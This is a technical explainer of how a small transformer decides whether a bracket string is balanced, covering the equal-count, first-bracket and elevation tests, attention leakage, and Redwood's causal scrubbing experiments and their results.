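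The hand-built network avoids some of the problems that a trained one faces, because it has no layer normalisation and its idealised attention divides the weight exactly equally among the highest-scoring positions and gives none to the rest. Its signals still become small on long strings. The smallest non-zero ratio after i brackets is 1/i, and the average error for a string of n brackets can be as small as 1/n². A threshold that separates such values from zero at one length will fail at some greater length, so a version that outputs yes or no needs a maximum length. Redwood's network accepts at most 40 brackets.

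Yang and colleagues say that transformers learn to simulate this algorithm in practice, citing the 2020 experiments. Those experiments support the averaging step but provide little evidence about how the second layer collects errors, because predicting the next legal character in a valid string requires only the current depth, not a record of earlier errors.

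## How the network checks equal counts and the first bracket

Head 0.0 writes a proportion at every position, but the equal-count test uses only the one at position 1, where the suffix is the whole string. There the head's output is approximately x·d, where d is the same fixed vector as before and x = 2p_1 − 1 is the surplus of `(` divided by the string's length. So x is zero when the totals match, positive when there are more `(` and negative when there are more `)`.

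Position 1 avoids one source of error. No brackets come before it, so none of head 0.0's attention can leak to earlier ones.

The signal can still be faint. The surplus in an even-length string is always even, so the smallest non-zero value of x in a string of 40 brackets is 2/40, or 0.05. Odd-length strings can have values closer to zero, such as 1/39, but Redwood's random strings all have even length.

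### Why a weighted sum cannot do the test

Suppose a later head copied x·d to the start position, where the final matrix takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. That sum would have the form αx + β, a straight line in x, so its value at zero would be the average of its values at x and −x.

The six-bracket strings `(())))`, `(()())` and `(()(()` have x = −1/3, 0 and 1/3 respectively. A score that is linear in x must put the balanced string halfway between the two unbalanced ones, so no threshold can separate it from both. A network that used such a score could penalise a surplus of `(` only by favouring a surplus of `)`.

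Two ReLU neurons with opposite slopes solve the problem:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The first neuron is active when there are more `(` than `)`, and the second when there are more `)` than `(`. The sum of their outputs is zero only when the counts are equal, so a weighted sum of the outputs can separate equal counts from unequal ones.

The size of |x| still varies a great deal. Among strings of 40 brackets with unequal totals, it runs from 0.05 to 1, so two surplus brackets would produce a twentieth of the signal that forty identical brackets produce. A second neuron on each side can level the signal off. For positive x, the combination

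ReLU(50x − 1) − ReLU(50x − 2)

is zero up to x = 0.02, climbs to 1 at x = 0.04 and stays there. A mirror-image pair does the same for negative x. Four neurons are therefore enough for a nearly yes-or-no answer on every string of even length that the network accepts.

The flat stretch around zero also means that small errors from head 0.0 produce no signal, but its width is a compromise. In the earlier example of uneven attention, a suffix with equal numbers of each bracket gave a proportion of 51.2%. An error of that size at position 1 would make x about 0.024 and produce about a fifth of the full signal on a string with equal totals. A wider flat stretch would prevent this, but one that extended to 0.05 would also hide real surpluses.

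Layer normalisation is also nonlinear, so in principle it could help with this. If d is at right angles to the rest of the vector at position 1, a non-zero x of either sign increases the divisor σ and shrinks the rest of the vector. But the addition to σ² is proportional to x², so at x = 0.05 it is 1/400 of its size at x = 1. The effect is therefore weakest on the strings that are hardest to judge.

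### What is known about the MLPs

The four-neuron design shows what an MLP could do. Redwood's researchers concluded from their earlier analysis that the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 do something similar, turning the proportion at position 1 into a yes-or-no feature. arena-in-12-weeks describes ARENA's checkpoint the same way, with MLP neurons producing a threshold-like distinction between zero and non-zero elevation.

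Neither account identifies the neurons that do this or gives their weights. ARENA's evidence consists of plots of neuron activity against elevation. As arena-in-12-weeks points out, such plots show that the neurons are associated with elevation, but not that the network needs them. A neuron's activity can track the totals closely even if later components don't use its output. A researcher could test whether the network needs the neurons that appear to detect a surplus of `(` by switching them off and checking whether it begins to accept strings like `(()(()`. But head 2.1 might still reject such strings, because any string with a surplus of `(` also fails the elevation test. Strings like `(())))` fail only on totals, so they would give a clearer test of the neurons that detect a surplus of `)`.

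Redwood's activation swaps do not isolate the MLPs either, because they treat every route from head 0.0 to heads 1.0 and 2.0 as a single connection. The results would be the same whichever components on those routes did the thresholding. Redwood lists the neuron-level account as future work.

Head 1.0 runs before the layer 1 MLP, so it can read only what layer 0 has produced. If head 1.0 copies a finished test result, the layer 0 MLP must have computed it alone. Head 2.0 runs later and can also use the output of the layer 1 MLP, which might sharpen the first result or correct some of its errors. No one has published a measurement of how much each MLP contributes.

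### Copying the result to the start position

The result is now at position 1, but the network takes its output from position 0. According to Redwood, heads 1.0 and 2.0 both move the result to position 0 by attending from position 0 to position 1.

An exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on reverse-engineering transformers, combines a head's value and output matrices into a single matrix, W_net. If a head at position 0 gives nearly all its attention to position 1, its output is approximately W_net x_1, where x_1 is the normalised vector at position 1. If it gives only 80% of its attention to position 1, its output is 80% of W_net x_1 plus contributions from the other positions.

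Position 0 always holds [BEGIN] and position 1 always has the same position code, so a query built from [BEGIN] and a key built from that code can make the head attend from position 0 to position 1 on any string. Only the value has to depend on the brackets.

The head applies W_net to that value rather than copying it exactly. The MLPs write their result along some direction at position 1, which may not be the direction that the final matrix uses to tell "balanced" from "unbalanced", so W_net has to map the first direction to the second. Anything at position 1 that W_net maps to zero never reaches position 0.

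A head of this kind carries everything at position 1 that lies along the directions it reads, whichever component wrote it. This may be why head 2.0 pushes about half of the strings that fail only the elevation test, such as `())(()`, towards "unbalanced". Redwood's initial evidence suggests that head 1.1 writes its signal about elevation failures at position 1, where head 2.0 would pick it up along with the count result. Head 1.0 cannot pick up this signal because it runs in parallel with head 1.1. If this explanation is right, head 1.0 should push fewer of these strings towards "unbalanced" than head 2.0.

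### Strings that begin with a closing bracket

The attribution plot showed that head 2.0 pushes strings such as `)(()` towards "unbalanced", even though they pass the equal-count test. Equal-count strings that begin with `)` make up about 6.3% of random 40-bracket strings, as do those that begin with `(`.

When Redwood's researchers recoloured that plot by the combined count test instead of the equal-count test, the colours matched head 2.0's pushes more closely. Head 1.0 gave similar results.

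The plot showed a push towards "unbalanced" on equal-count strings that begin with `)`, but the researchers could not tell by eye how large it was compared with the push on strings with unequal counts.

Head 2.0 might instead be responding to a failed elevation test, perhaps through head 1.1. If a string has equal totals and begins with `)`, the rest of it must contain one more `(` than `)`, so the elevation at position 2 is −1 and the string fails the elevation test as well. The results for head 1.0 count against this explanation. Head 1.0 cannot receive anything from head 1.1, and after layer 0 the vector at position 1 holds little besides the first bracket's own code and weighted averages over the string. If head 1.0 reads only that position, the first bracket is the simplest explanation for its response. Redwood's description of the network also scored higher in the swapping tests once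 the researchers added the first-bracket test.

This test is easier for the network than the equal-count test. The code for the first bracket is already in the residual stream at position 1, and a weighted sum can tell one code from the other. A head could copy the difference directly, or the MLPs could include it in their calculation. For example, let t be 1 if the string begins with `)` and 0 if it begins with `(`, and give the two neurons the inputs x + t/2 and −x + t/2. The same pair then performs the whole combined count test:

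| String | x | First bracket | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Combined count test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 0 | `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| `())(()` | 0 | `(` | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| `(()(()` | 1/3 | `(` | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | fails |
| `(())))` | −1/3 | `(` | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | fails |
| `)(()` | 0 | `)` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | fails |

Redwood's researchers say the MLPs compute the combined test at position 1, which fits the second arrangement. In their swapping experiment, they trace the first bracket's code to heads 1.0 and 2.0 by any route that avoids layer 0's attention heads, so the result is compatible with either arrangement.

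The network could also compare the totals at position 0, which can attend to every bracket too, and avoid the copying step. It may use position 1 because that position already holds the first bracket's code, which makes both parts of the combined test available in one place, but this is conjecture.

### What a redundant check could add

A program that ran the equal-count and elevation tests exactly would not need to check the first bracket, because those tests already reject any string that begins with `)`. If the string's counts of `(` and `)` differ, it fails the equal-count test. If they match, the elevation at position 2 is −1, so the string fails the elevation test.

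The network runs both tests only approximately, so the extra check could help. An elevation of −1 at position 2 is the smallest possible failure for a suffix of that length. In a string of 40 brackets, head 0.0's uneven attention can produce errors nearly as large as the signal from this failure. A later suffix often fails by more, but in a string that consists of `)(` followed by a balanced string, such as `)(()`, the elevation is negative only at position 2. The signal from the first bracket, by contrast, is equally strong at every string length.

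Such strings are rare, making up 1 in 39 of the 40-bracket strings that have equal totals and begin with `)`, and about 1 in 620 of all 40-bracket strings. The network can't be getting many of them wrong, given its accuracy on random strings, but the published results don't show whether it would misclassify them without the first-bracket check.

Redwood's detailed analysis of head 0.0 leaves out the case of a `)`. If the head's average is less accurate there, the check would also compensate for the error.

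Neither benefit explains how training produced the check, and Redwood's write-up doesn't explain it either. The network may have learned the check early because it is easy. Half of all random strings begin with `)`, and all of these are unbalanced. A network that had learned nothing about proportions could therefore reject about half of the unbalanced strings in its random training data by looking only at the first token. The network might then have kept the check after developing more general tests, either because the check still corrected a few errors or because nothing in training pushed the network to remove it. Researchers could test this by examining copies of the network saved at different stages of training to see whether the response to the first bracket appears before the response to unequal totals.

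## How the network checks that elevation never falls below zero

The string `())(()` is unbalanced, but it passes the combined count test because it begins with `(` and has three brackets of each kind. The network needs the elevation test to reject it. Redwood's researchers describe two stages in that test. First, the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 turn the open proportion at each position into a local pass or fail. Head 2.1 then attends from the start position to any position that failed, and writes a vector at the start position that pushes the verdict towards "unbalanced".

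### A pass or fail at each position

A position fails when its open proportion is above 0.5. (The reversed inequality in Redwood's write-up would reject every non-empty balanced string, because each one ends in `)`, where the proportion is zero.)

Write x_i for 2p_i − 1, which is positive exactly when position i fails. The equal-count test has to detect departures from zero in both directions, but this test only has to detect positive values, so two ReLU neurons can do the job of four. For example,

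ReLU(100x_i − 1) − ReLU(100x_i − 2)

is zero for every negative x_i and for positive values up to 0.01. It reaches 1 at x_i = 0.02 and stays there.

The threshold has to be finer than the one for equal counts. The smallest surplus at position 1 gives a signal of 0.05, but suffixes can have odd lengths, and one extra `(` in a suffix of 39 gives only 1/39, or about 0.026. The earlier pair of neurons, which rose from 0 to 1 between 0.02 and 0.04, would output less than a third of their full signal for that failure. But head 0.0's uneven attention could give a suffix with equal counts an apparent x_i of 0.024, as in the earlier example, and the finer threshold would count that as a complete failure.

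An MLP applies the same weights at every position, so one set of neurons can serve both tests. A neuron that responds to a surplus of `(` is useful at position 1 for the equal-count test and at every position for the elevation test. A neuron that responds to a surplus of `)` is useful only at position 1, because at later positions it would also be active on balanced strings. In `(()())`, for example, five of the six suffixes have more `)` than `(`. Head 2.1 would have to ignore that neuron's output, while heads 1.0 and 2.0 would have to use it.

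This is a sketch of what the MLPs could do. Redwood's researchers do not say which neurons carry out the test, and they call their explanation of head 2.1's input "especially vague". Head 2.1 is in the last layer, so it can use the outputs of both earlier MLPs, and the researchers have not worked out what each one contributes.

### Combining the results with attention

A string is unbalanced if even one position fails, so head 2.1 has to compute something like a logical "or" across as many as 40 positions. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which seems badly suited to this because, if the head attended evenly to every position, one failure in a long string would make up only a small part of the average.

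Softmax lets the head avoid this by giving failing positions higher scores. Suppose that the score from the start position is s for a position that fails and 0 for one that passes. Suppose also that a failing position supplies a vector u, which points towards "unbalanced", and that a passing position supplies nothing. If k of the N tokens are at failing positions, the head's output is

k·exp(s) / (k·exp(s) + N − k) × u.

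The table gives the size of that fraction for a string of 40 brackets, where [BEGIN] and [END] bring N to 42.

| Score advantage s | 1 position fails | 5 positions fail | 20 positions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 48% |
| 3 | 33% | 73% | 95% |
| 6 | 91% | 98% | over 99% |

When the score advantage s is 0, the output is proportional to the number of failures. When s is 6, one failure produces nearly as much output as twenty. If nothing fails, the output is zero for any s. A large enough s therefore makes the average behave almost like an "or".

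The head can get both the score and the vector from the same MLP feature. Its key matrix can turn the feature into a high score, and its value and output matrices can turn it into a vector that favours "unbalanced". The hand-built network of Yang and colleagues averages errors evenly over the whole string instead of raising the scores of failing positions.

With an "or", one false alarm is enough to reject a balanced string. If each of 40 positions had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of balanced strings would be rejected. The real network rarely makes mistakes on random strings, so its local results must be much more reliable than that, at least on balanced strings.

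Redwood's researchers report that head 2.1's attention concentrates on failing positions in practice, but they give no attention weights, so the scores in the table are only illustrations. Such a pattern would not prove that the head enforces the rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes heads in other bracket classifiers whose attention depends on whether a position breaks the rule. Disabling these heads showed that some kinds work against the rule.

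### The two stages on one string

In `())(()`, only position 4 has an open proportion above 0.5. Its open proportion is 2/3, so x_4 is 1/3. This is far above any threshold the network would need, so the MLPs mark position 4 as a failure and the other five as passes.

The string `())(()` has eight tokens, including [BEGIN] and [END]. With the score advantage of 6 from the table, head 2.1 gives position 4 about 98% of its attention and writes almost the full vector u at the start position. On `(()())`, no position fails and the head writes nothing. On `(()(()`, positions 1, 2 and 4 all fail and together receive over 99% of the attention, so the output is almost the same as for `())(()`.

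Head 2.1's push also has to be strong enough to outweigh the other two heads. If heads 1.0 and 2.0 ran only the combined count test, both would push `())(()` towards "balanced". If each head added +1 to the logit difference when its test passed, and head 2.1 added only −1 when its test failed, the total would be +1 and the network would classify the string as balanced. With −4 instead, the total would be −2. A failure therefore has to count for more than a pass, unless a constant term elsewhere in the network already favours "unbalanced". In the real network, head 2.1 may not need to push as hard on some strings, because head 2.0 pushes about half of those that fail only the elevation test towards "unbalanced".

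### Attention that leaks to earlier brackets

From every position after the first, head 0.0 gives some attention to the brackets before that position as well as to the suffix. The open proportion it writes therefore also depends on those earlier brackets, which the description so far has left out.

Redwood's researchers found that the attention to earlier brackets is fairly flat, so they treated it as evenly spread. Take position q in a string of n brackets. The prefix is now everything before position q, which is q − 1 brackets, and the suffix is the remaining n − q + 1. Let b be the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Each bracket in the prefix then gets

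b / (q − 1)

of the attention, and each bracket in the suffix gets

(1 − b) / (n − q + 1).

(The write-up gives the first of these as 1/(q − 1), leaving out the b. The prefix would then take all the attention by itself, with none left for the suffix.)

If p_prefix and p_suffix are the shares of `(` in the two parts, the head writes something close to the adjusted open proportion:

p_adj = b·p_prefix + (1 − b)·p_suffix.

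The researchers calculated b for each position and string length from the attention pattern. The value of b does not depend on which brackets the string contains, because the attention from a `(` is nearly the same whether it attends to a `(` or a `)`.

They also found that a bracket in the suffix always gets more attention than one in the prefix. That gives an upper limit on b. Writing the condition as

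b / (q − 1) < (1 − b) / (n − q + 1)

and multiplying out gives bn < q − 1, or b < (q − 1)/n. The limit is the share that the prefix would get if the head attended evenly to the whole string.

### Proof that the leak is harmless when the counts are equal

The adjusted test fails a position when p_adj is above 0.5. When a string has as many `(` as `)`, this test agrees with the plain test at every position. The leak from brackets before position q, which have no bearing on whether the suffix passes, therefore doesn't change the verdict for these strings.

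At position 1 there is no prefix, so b is zero and the two proportions are the same. For any later position, let w = (q − 1)/n, the fraction of the string that lies in the prefix. The open proportion of the whole string is the average of the two parts, weighted by their lengths:

p_1 = w·p_prefix + (1 − w)·p_suffix.

Equal counts make p_1 = 1/2. Subtracting p_1 from p_suffix gives

p_suffix − 1/2 = w(p_suffix − p_prefix).

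Subtracting it from p_adj gives

p_adj − 1/2 = (w − b)(p_suffix − p_prefix).

Both right-hand sides are multiples of p_suffix − p_prefix. The multiplier in the first line, w, is positive because q is at least 2, and the multiplier in the second, w − b, is positive because b is less than (q − 1)/n. The two left-hand sides therefore have the same sign or are both zero. This means the two tests agree, since p_adj is above 0.5 exactly when p_suffix is.

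If the counts of `(` and `)` are equal, a surplus of `(` in the suffix means a surplus of `)` in the prefix. Attention to the prefix pulls the average back towards 0.5, but not past it as long as the suffix gets more attention per bracket.

Dividing one equation by the other shows how much signal the leak costs:

p_adj − 1/2 = (1 − b/w)(p_suffix − 1/2).

At position 4 of `())(()`, the prefix is `())` and w is 1/2. If b is 0.2, the adjusted proportion is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.6. The position still fails, but by 0.1 instead of 0.167. If b reached w, every position would have an adjusted proportion of 0.5, and the head's output would carry no information about where the elevation fell below zero.

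This loss is smallest where it would do the most harm. Suppose each bracket in the suffix gets ten times as much attention as each bracket in the prefix. The table uses this invented ratio to calculate the signal, 2p − 1, from a suffix with one `(` too many, for strings with 20 brackets of each kind.

| Length of suffix | Attention leaked to prefix | Signal without leak | Signal with leak |
|---|---|---|---|
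| 1 | 80% | 1.000 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.333 | 0.134 |
| 9 | 26% | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| 19 | 10% | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| 37 | 1% | 0.027 | 0.024 |

A short suffix starts with a strong signal but loses most of it because much of the attention goes to the long prefix, while a long suffix starts with a weak signal and keeps nearly all of it. With this ratio, the signal for every failure in the table stays above 0.02, the level at which the pair of neurons described earlier reaches its full output.

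### Strings on which the two tests differ

The proof doesn't apply when the counts are unequal. In `)))))(`, the last bracket is an unmatched `(`, so position 6 has an open proportion of 1 and fails the plain test. All five brackets before it are `)`. If 60% of the attention leaks to them, which is within the limit of 5/6, the adjusted proportion is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. All six positions then pass the adjusted test, so the whole string passes.

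A position can also pass the plain test but fail the adjusted one. At position 3 of `(()(()`, the suffix is `)(()`, which has two brackets of each kind and so passes the plain test. The prefix is `((`, so with b = 0.2 the adjusted proportion is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6, and the position fails. This is consistent with a puzzling result from Redwood's swapping tests, in which head 2.1 could treat a position as evidence against a string even though nothing was wrong with its suffix.

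A position where p_adj is above 0.5 but p_suffix is not can't cause the adjusted test to reject a string that the plain test accepts. At such a position, the prefix must have a surplus of `(`. The whole-string proportion p_1 gives the prefix more weight than p_adj does, because w is greater than b, so p_1 must also be above 0.5 and the string fails the plain test at position 1.

The adjusted test misses some strings that the plain test rejects, but these all have more `)` than `(`, so the equal-count test rejects them. If a suffix fails the plain test but passes the adjusted one, the prefix must have enough surplus `)` to bring p_adj down to 0.5 or below. p_1 gives the prefix more weight, which lowers the average further, so p_1 must be below 0.5.

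A network that used the adjusted proportion instead of the plain one could therefore still classify every string correctly. The training labels would not penalise the leak itself, although the weaker signals might make some strings harder to classify.

### Which proportion head 2.1 follows

If head 2.1 responds to the worst position in a string, it should push harder towards "unbalanced" as the largest open proportion in the string rises above 0.5. Redwood's researchers plotted the head's direct attribution against that maximum and found many exceptions. A string that ends in `(` has an open proportion of 1 at its last position, but head 2.1 gave many such strings no clear push towards "unbalanced".

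These strings often have many more `)` than `(`, as the adjusted proportion would predict. For example, a string of 40 brackets might have 13 `(` and 26 `)` before a final `(`. With the ten-to-one ratio used above, the last position gives about 80% of its attention to the 39 earlier brackets. The adjusted proportion there is (13 + 10)/(39 + 10), or about 0.47, so the last bracket passes.

Plotting head 2.1's attribution against the largest adjusted proportion instead showed a much clearer relationship. This relationship also explains many of head 2.1's apparent mistakes in the earlier plot against head 2.0.

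The researchers judged the improvement from the plots and reported no correlation. The adjusted proportion also includes the prefix, so it depends partly on the string's overall totals. If head 2.1 were separately sensitive to unequal totals, the adjusted proportion might track it better for that reason alone. But the researchers took b from head 0.0's attention pattern and did not tune it to fit head 2.1, which makes the improvement better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Using the adjusted proportion in the swapping tests also raised the score for this part of the explanation from 77% to 84%.

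There is still less evidence for the elevation test than for the equal-count test. arena-in-12-weeks makes the same judgement about ARENA's checkpoint, and the exercises it assigns from the bracket notebook stop at the circuit for total elevation.

### Information at the [END] position

Head 2.1 can also attend to [END], the token after the last bracket. The elevation test does not apply there because the position holds no bracket, but the vector at [END] carries some information about whether the last bracket was `(` or `)`. Redwood's researchers found this by replacing head 2.1's input at one position at a time and looking for patterns in the strings that gave a high loss.

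That bracket can be enough to reject a string by itself, since a final `(` always fails the elevation test.

The researchers added this to their explanation by allowing swaps between [END] positions only when the two strings ended in the same kind of bracket. The loss fell modestly, by about two standard errors.

They do not say which component puts the information there. [END] has the same starting code in every string of a given length, and an MLP cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head in layer 0 or 1 must bring it from elsewhere in the string.

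A second source may help because the leak weakens head 0.0's signal most at the last position, where the suffix is shortest. In the table above, a final `(` keeps less than a fifth of its signal even when the counts are equal. Information at [END] could make up for some of that loss, though no one has tested whether the network uses it this way. It can't be a reliable check for a final `(`, because head 2.1 does not push all strings that end in `(` clearly towards "unbalanced"; those with a large surplus of `)` are an exception.

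## Testing the explanation by swapping activations

Most of the evidence so far comes from the network's weights, attention patterns and attribution plots. Redwood's researchers tested the explanation more directly with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations throughout the network with activations from other strings. They then checked how this affected the network's output.

Any explanation of the network implies that some of these replacements should make no difference. For example, if head 2.1 encodes only whether a string passes the elevation test, replacing its output on one passing string with its output on another should not affect the result. The researchers made every replacement their explanation allowed, all at once, and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

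### Which swaps an explanation allows

The researchers first write the explanation as a diagram of simple steps, such as "equal-count test", and match each step to a component of the network. Chan and colleagues treat the diagram as a list of what a swap must preserve, so a swap can replace anything that is not in the diagram.

If the diagram matches a component to a test, that component can take its output from any string with the same result on the test. A component left out of the diagram can take its output from any string. The researchers draw each string at random from the dataset, with all eligible strings equally likely.

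The method tests a weaker claim than the one in the diagram. It checks whether strings with the same test result are interchangeable, but not how the network represents that result. The explanations "head 2.1 signals that a string passes" and "head 2.1 signals that a string fails" allow the same swaps, so they would get the same score.

Making all the swaps at once matters because one component can compensate for another. Heads 1.0 and 2.0, for example, seem to carry much the same information. If the researchers replaced only head 1.0's output, head 2.0 might keep the model's answer correct and hide a mistake in the description of head 1.0.

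### One trial from start to finish

Experiment 1a tests a simple version of the explanation, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the equal-count test, head 2.1 runs the elevation test, and no other component makes an important direct contribution to the verdict. Each trial uses five strings. The table shows one possible draw when the reference string is `(()())`.

| Role | Example | What it must share with the reference | What it supplies |
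|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `(()())` | – | The correct answer |
| Input for head 1.0 | `())(()` | Result of the equal-count test | Head 1.0's output |
| Input for head 2.0 | `)(()` | Result of the equal-count test | Head 2.0's output |
| Input for head 2.1 | `(())))` | Result of the elevation test | Head 2.1's output |
| Input for everything else | `(()(()` | Nothing | The other seven terms at position 0 |

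The reference passes both tests, so the strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 must each have as many opening as closing parentheses, and the string for head 2.1 must have no negative elevation. The last string supplies the starting code and the outputs of the other three heads and the three MLPs. The researchers add the ten terms, then apply the final normalisation and matrix to classify the result as balanced or unbalanced.

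They score that output against the reference's label, "balanced", although they never run the network on the reference itself. In this example, all four strings they run are unbalanced, but the network should still output "balanced" if the claim is right. If it gave "balanced" a probability of 0.1, the loss would be −ln(0.1), or about 2.3.

This draw would probably make the model's output worse, because `)(()` begins with `)` and head 2.0 pushes such strings towards "unbalanced". That is a fault in the claim, which the test is meant to expose.

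Most draws test the explanation less strictly. About 26% of Redwood's strings are balanced. If they all had 40 brackets, about three-quarters of the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets would be balanced, as would about three-quarters of those that pass the elevation test. When the reference string is balanced, a typical swap therefore replaces a head's output on one balanced string with its output on another.

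### Why the network first becomes a tree

In an ordinary run, the network computes head 0.0's output once, and several later components use it. The trial above requires computing that output twice, on `)(()` for head 2.0 and on `(())))` for head 2.1.

The researchers therefore rewrite the network as a tree, in which each path from the input to the output has its own copy of the components along it, with the same weights as the originals. The tree gives exactly the same output as the original network when every branch receives the same string, but the researchers can also give different strings to different branches.

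The tree also separates a head's direct contribution from its indirect ones. Head 1.0 writes to position 0, where the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 can read its output before the final step. In experiment 1a, only the direct connection uses the string chosen for head 1.0. The MLP outputs and the copy of head 1.0 that feeds them come from the random string.

Within a branch, all components that are left out of the diagram and feed into the same later component share one random string. Chan and colleagues chose this rule because the result would otherwise depend on how finely a researcher divided the network. For example, splitting a layer's output into separate heads would create more independent draws without changing what the network computes.

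### Why the replacements come from real strings

Chan and colleagues want to know whether a component's output carries relevant information about the particular input, so they replace it with the component's output on a random string. This removes that information but keeps the range of values that the component normally produces. A more common test sets the output to zero or to its average over the dataset. They object that this tests whether the network could do without the component.

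They illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that normally uses two modules but switches to a third if the second outputs zero. Setting the second module's output to zero would do little harm, so the module would look unimportant. Replacing it with the module's output on another input would give the model wrong information without triggering the switch, so performance would drop.

Zeroing a head's output in the bracket network would also disturb the final layer normalisation. A replacement output from a real string usually has a normal size, which reduces this side effect but does not remove it.

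### Loss recovered

Two baselines set the scale. The untouched network has a loss of 0.0003. When the researchers shuffle its outputs randomly among the inputs, the loss rises to 4.30 and accuracy falls to 61%. The score for an experiment with loss L is

loss recovered = 1 − (L − 0.0003) / 4.30.

Strictly, the divisor should be the difference between the two baselines, but the lower one, 0.0003, is too small to matter. Experiment 1a has a loss of 0.52, so it recovers 1 − 0.52/4.30, or about 88%.

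The shuffled loss is high because the network is so confident. About 39% of the shuffled answers are wrong, so wrong answers have an average loss of about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

Chan and colleagues treat loss recovered as a convenient way to compare losses, not as a meaningful fraction. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and a score of 72% does not mean the researchers understand 72% of the computation.

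Each experiment uses 2,000 trials, with strings drawn from a set of 100,000. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| 0b | Outputs shuffled at random | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the equal-count test; head 2.1 runs the elevation test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
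| 1b | 1a with the first-bracket test added | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying on head 0.0 and the first bracket | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 2b | 2a, with φ standing in for head 0.0's output | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, with head 2.1 checking each position separately | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with the adjusted open proportion | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
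| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

(The write-up has two small inconsistencies here. Its formula gives 87% for experiment 2a, not 88%, and its text puts the loss for 2b at 0.56. Neither affects the comparisons below.)

Between experiments, some changes to the claims correct the description of what a component detects, which should lower the loss if the correction is right. Others add detail about how the network detects it. This allows more swaps, so it usually raises the loss unless the detail is exactly right.

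### Adding the first-bracket test

In experiment 1a, the average loss was 1.31 on balanced references and 0.25 on unbalanced ones, so the swaps mostly made the network reject strings it should have accepted.

Strings such as `)(()` explain part of this. They have as many `(` as `)`, so experiment 1a lets them stand in for a balanced string at heads 1.0 and 2.0, even though a `)` at the start makes those heads push towards rejection. If all the strings had 40 brackets, about 13% of those with equal totals would start with `)`. The two heads use separate draws, so in about a quarter of the trials with a balanced reference, at least one of them would receive a string that starts with `)`.

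Experiment 1b replaces the equal-count test with the combined count test, so a string that begins with `)` can no longer stand in for a balanced one. The loss on balanced references fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

The change also allows new swaps, which could have raised the loss on unbalanced references. For example, `)(()` and `(())))` can now stand in for each other because both fail the combined count test. If heads 1.0 and 2.0 responded much more weakly to an opening `)` than to unequal totals, these swaps would have made some unbalanced strings look balanced. Instead, the loss on unbalanced references fell from 0.25 to 0.18.

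One likely reason is that unbalanced references such as `)(()` now get better replacements. In experiment 1a, the activations of heads 1.0 and 2.0 could come from any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and most of those strings were balanced. In 1b, they must come from a string that fails the combined count test, so both heads push towards the correct answer.

The overall improvement, from 0.52 to 0.30, is more than four times the standard error of the difference, which is good evidence that the two heads respond to the first bracket as well as to the totals.

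A score of 88% alone would not have revealed the missing test. The equal-count test and the combined count test usually agree, and a wrong description lowers the score only when they differ. To find such gaps, Redwood's researchers recommend running an experiment twice, with and without the swaps at one component, and examining which replacements lower the score most.

Experiment 1b still allows some swaps that the attribution plots suggest are harmful. For example, `())(()` passes the combined count test, so it can replace a balanced string at head 2.0. But head 2.0 pushes about half of such strings towards "unbalanced". If all the strings had 40 brackets, about one in seven of those that pass the combined count test would be of this kind. These strings may account for some of the remaining loss on balanced references.

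The seven terms from the random string may also account for some of the loss. About three-quarters of the random strings are unbalanced, so any direct effect of those terms would tend to favour rejection. The experiment tests all of these claims together, so it cannot show how much each contributes to the loss.

### Tracing the count back to head 0.0

Experiment 1b tests a claim about what heads 1.0 and 2.0 detect, but not how they detect it. Any string chosen for head 2.0 runs through all the earlier layers, so the claim would hold even if some other component counted the brackets. Experiment 2a adds the claim that both heads rely on two pieces of information at position 1: the output of head 0.0 and the code for the first bracket.

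To test this, the researchers draw strings in stages. Suppose the reference is again `(()())` and the string drawn for head 1.0 is `())(()`, which also passes the combined count test. Head 0.0's output then comes from another string that passes that test, such as `(())`. The first bracket's code comes from any string that begins with `(`, such as `(())))`. All other inputs to head 1.0 come from random strings.

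The network never runs on `())(()`, which only sets the conditions for the later draws. Head 2.0 gets its own set of strings in the same way. In total, the network runs on ten strings, five of which must meet a condition.

The loss rose from 0.30 to 0.55, so the more detailed explanation leaves out something the network uses. One candidate is the signal about elevation failures that head 1.1 may pass to head 2.0 through position 1. Experiment 2a treats this route as unimportant, so it takes the signal from a random string. This can give a balanced reference a failure signal or remove a signal that would have helped the network reject an unbalanced one. The researchers think this probably explains some of the increase.

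The design of the experiment may add a little to the loss. Head 0.0's string has to match on the combined count test, not on equal totals alone, so it can fail the test for a different reason than head 1.0's string. For example, if the string drawn for head 1.0 is `(()(()`, which fails because its totals differ, head 0.0's output may come from `)(()`, which fails only because of its first bracket. The code for the first bracket must still come from a string that begins with `(`. Head 1.0 could then receive inputs that indicate equal totals and an opening `(`, and wrongly output a pass. If all the strings had 40 brackets, this would happen in only about 3% of the draws for each head when the reference fails the combined count test, so it cannot explain much of the loss.

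The researchers also ran a control in which head 0.0's output along these routes came from a completely random string. It recovered 84%, which they describe as significantly less than 88%. The difference shows that the heads use information from head 0.0, but it is only four percentage points, so most of the 88% does not depend on getting this part of the explanation right.

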